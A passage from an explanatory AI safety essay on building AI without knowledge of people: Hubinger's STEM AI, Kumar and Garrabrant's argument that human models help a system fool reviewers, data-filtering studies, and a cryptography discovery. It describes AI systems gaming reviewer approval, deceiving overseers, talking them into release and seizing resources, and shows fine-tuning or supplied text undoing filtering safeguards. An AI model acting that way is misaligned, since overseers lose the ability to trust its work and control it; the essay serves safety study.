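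One concession is to avoid or fake some of the suffering. Any agent with goals will prefer some outcomes to others, but Cannell thinks human and animal pain goes beyond such preferences, and that agents might not need it. The other concession is to save the agents and revive them later. He estimated that storing a human-sized mind would cost about $100 a year, so storing 1,000 would cost $100,000 a year, and less with compression. On future hardware as efficient as the brain, running one would use about 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, costing roughly $10.

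Storing the agents would partly address Chalmers's worry that switching off a world of conscious minds would be a form of genocide. But it would not make up for what they had suffered, or for deceiving them about their whole lives. The designers also could not ask for the agents' consent beforehand, because explaining the test would spoil it.

The promise of revival is also weakest for the agents that fail. Cannell writes that nobody wants to give resources to completely unaligned minds, yet a search for good designs would create many bad ones. Designers would then have a reason never to revive agents that they themselves had made dangerous, even if those agents can suffer.

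## An AI that knows mathematics but not people

Cannell wants AIs to grow up among others and learn to care about them, which would also teach them a lot about how people think. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the opposite approach, which he called *STEM AI*, in a 2020 survey of proposals for building safe advanced AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else.

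A system that designs drugs has to learn real chemistry, so its knowledge isolation is only partial. It would know how two molecules bind without knowing that people get sick. Hubinger thought that even this restricted system might help cure major diseases, and that its economic benefits could exceed those of any other kind of advanced AI.

### How a model of people could be misused

Hubinger drew on *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), in which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more research on AI that has no *human model*, meaning an internal model of what people prefer, approve of or do. To deceive someone, a system has to predict what they will notice and believe, and how they will react. A good human model would help it find the mistakes its overseers tend to make, while a system without one would mostly have to find a successful trick by luck.

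The same knowledge makes a system's work harder to check. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a city's transit network, and engineers who review its designs before building anything. Suppose that half the designs are good, and that reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones (the numbers are invented). The chance that an approved design is good is then

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

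Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers look for, and its bad designs are so convincing that reviewers approve 90% of them. The chance that an approved design is good falls to 0.51, so the review is almost worthless. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If training rewards approval, the system will learn whatever earns it, like a pupil who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

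Removing the AI's model of humans doesn't completely solve this problem. Like Chalmers's observers, engineers who keep adjusting the system until a design passes can still select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, not throughout the system's own search for a design.

They also worry about bugs that make a system pursue the opposite of its goal. Such a bug would only make a puzzle-solving system bad at puzzles, but it could make a system that understood what people value pursue what they most dislike. OpenAI once had a bug like this while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text because OpenAI had told the raters to give such text very low scores.

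### What the system couldn't do

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is unclear how to use a system without a human model well. It can't learn what people want, so people have to specify each task completely, and they usually leave out something they care about. Told to minimise the average journey time, a system designing a transit network might run express trains past bedroom windows all night and close every stop in a small suburb. Unlike a system that understood people, it would have no reason to ask whether they meant this, so its designers would have to foresee every such mistake themselves.

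Many useful tasks also involve people, including teaching, nursing, management and most of politics. One critic of the proposal argued that the most useful AIs will be those that take in the most information about what people want, so developers who left that information out would fall behind competitors who included it. STEM AI also couldn't help with research on making other AIs serve human values. Hubinger warned that STEM AI might make dangerous AI easier to build without making it safer.

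Another objection is that people could not supervise how the system thinks without teaching it about themselves. This is a problem for Hubinger's plan to inspect the system's internal workings. Inspection alone reveals nothing to the system, but retraining it after every unwelcome thought would teach it what its developers dislike and can detect.

Finally, information about people is hard to keep out of an AI's training. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, as do the rules of a simulated world. Scientific papers contain far more, since they include authors' names, thanks to colleagues and arguments meant to persuade reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. That depends on the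 world, since some of the chasing and hiding that XLand's agents practised might also work on people.

### Evidence from filtering training data

Nobody appears to have built a STEM AI, but researchers have trained language models on text with one subject removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded the 8% to 10% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but they did no better than guessing on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

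To test whether this ignorance would last, the team trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the initial training. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

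Supplying the facts in the input was much more effective. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract, so they could use facts they hadn't learned in training. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the forbidden subject, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the team both trained a model further and gave it the text.

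Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and hid individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents. One reason was that models can learn from stray fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. With this finer filter, a model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting the computation to about a thirtieth. The finer filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, but not of other subjects.

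Other results suggest that ignorance is easier to reverse. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi also filtered out medicine, then measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. When they had also trained the model against medical documents during its original training, it needed 2.1 million tokens, still only 0.01% as much text as that training used. The ignorance of O'Brien and colleagues' models may have seemed more durable partly because answering specialist questions takes precise facts, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style.

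The cause of that durability is also disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that missing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning and may explain little of the difference O'Brien and colleagues found.

A model might also work out missing knowledge from what remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter. Some evidence comes from Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that a little further training on one virus's close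 relatives let the model predict that virus's sequence about as well as the harmless sequences it already knew. Training on more distant relatives helped much less. Even before this training, the model's internal states contained some information about how mutations affect the missing viruses.

If this pattern holds more widely, a system that knows only subjects far from the study of people, such as pure mathematics, would stay ignorant of people longer than one that knows closer subjects, such as evolutionary biology or neuroscience.

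### Why people are harder to filter out

Removing knowledge of people would be much harder than removing knowledge of one specialist subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed less than a tenth of their documents using a list of terms, but nearly everything people write reveals something about people. A filter strict enough to remove all such information would leave almost no ordinary text. Filters also make mistakes, and accurate labels for such large collections are hard to obtain, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

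O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. Deceiving people probably depends on both. A system might need facts to impersonate a particular bank, but it could learn from many kinds of experience that hiding a mistake is sometimes useful.

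Developers who wanted a STEM AI would therefore probably have to start with formal or generated data rather than filter information about people out of ordinary text. The filtering experiments can't show how well starting with such data would work, because all their language models learned about people from the rest of their training text.

### A mathematical discovery that could harm people

A system that knew nothing about people could still produce something dangerous to them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum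 computers, do not have these weaknesses. Both companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

These models almost certainly had knowledge of the world. The statement doesn't describe their training, but both companies build general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of human text. The discovery is therefore not evidence that an AI trained only on abstract problems could do the same. It does count against the idea that abstract ability is harmless, because what the models found is dangerous however they learned to find it.

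RSA, a common encryption method, is a simple example, although the companies did not name the algorithms affected. An RSA public key includes a number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. A few minutes with a calculator is enough to factor 3,233 into 53 and 61, but the numbers in real keys have hundreds of digits, and no publicly known method can factor them on ordinary computers in a practical amount of time. An AI could discover a fast method without knowing that anyone had a secret to protect, and the method would become dangerous once it reached a person who did know.

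Ignorance of the world could even remove a safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the measures that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A model can refuse such a request only if it recognises what is being requested. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and that it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, probably because medical words were unfamiliar to it. But to a STEM AI, a factoring problem would look like any other mathematics problem. People, or separate programs with knowledge of what cryptography is for, would have to screen the questions it receives and the answers it gives.

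### Which dangers would remain

Even if a system knows nothing about people, someone can misuse its results, and it can cause harm that doesn't require understanding people. Hubinger expected that the most capable STEM AIs would probably develop goals that put them at odds with us, since more computing power and materials help with almost any goal. A system could take these resources without knowing that they belonged to anyone. It could also build another system that does learn about people. Hubinger suggested either preventing the system from forming its own goals or ensuring that it never plans beyond its current task, but he thought it was unclear how to choose between them.

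Ignorance of people could reduce only the dangers that depend on predicting them, such as the system talking overseers into releasing it, hiding flaws from reviewers or making effective threats. It might also reduce the risk of creating minds that suffer, because a very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious. But these benefits last only while the system stays ignorant. Models trained on filtered data can use the missing facts when they appear in the input, which suggests that a system working with people would soon learn about them.

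A system that received only formal problems and returned only proofs for a computer to check could stay ignorant of people much longer. But knowing about people would give it little help in passing off bad work as good, because a proof checker can't be flattered or misled about what people want. Such knowledge would matter much more for an AI that designs transit systems for human reviewers, and that AI could hardly avoid learning about people from its work.
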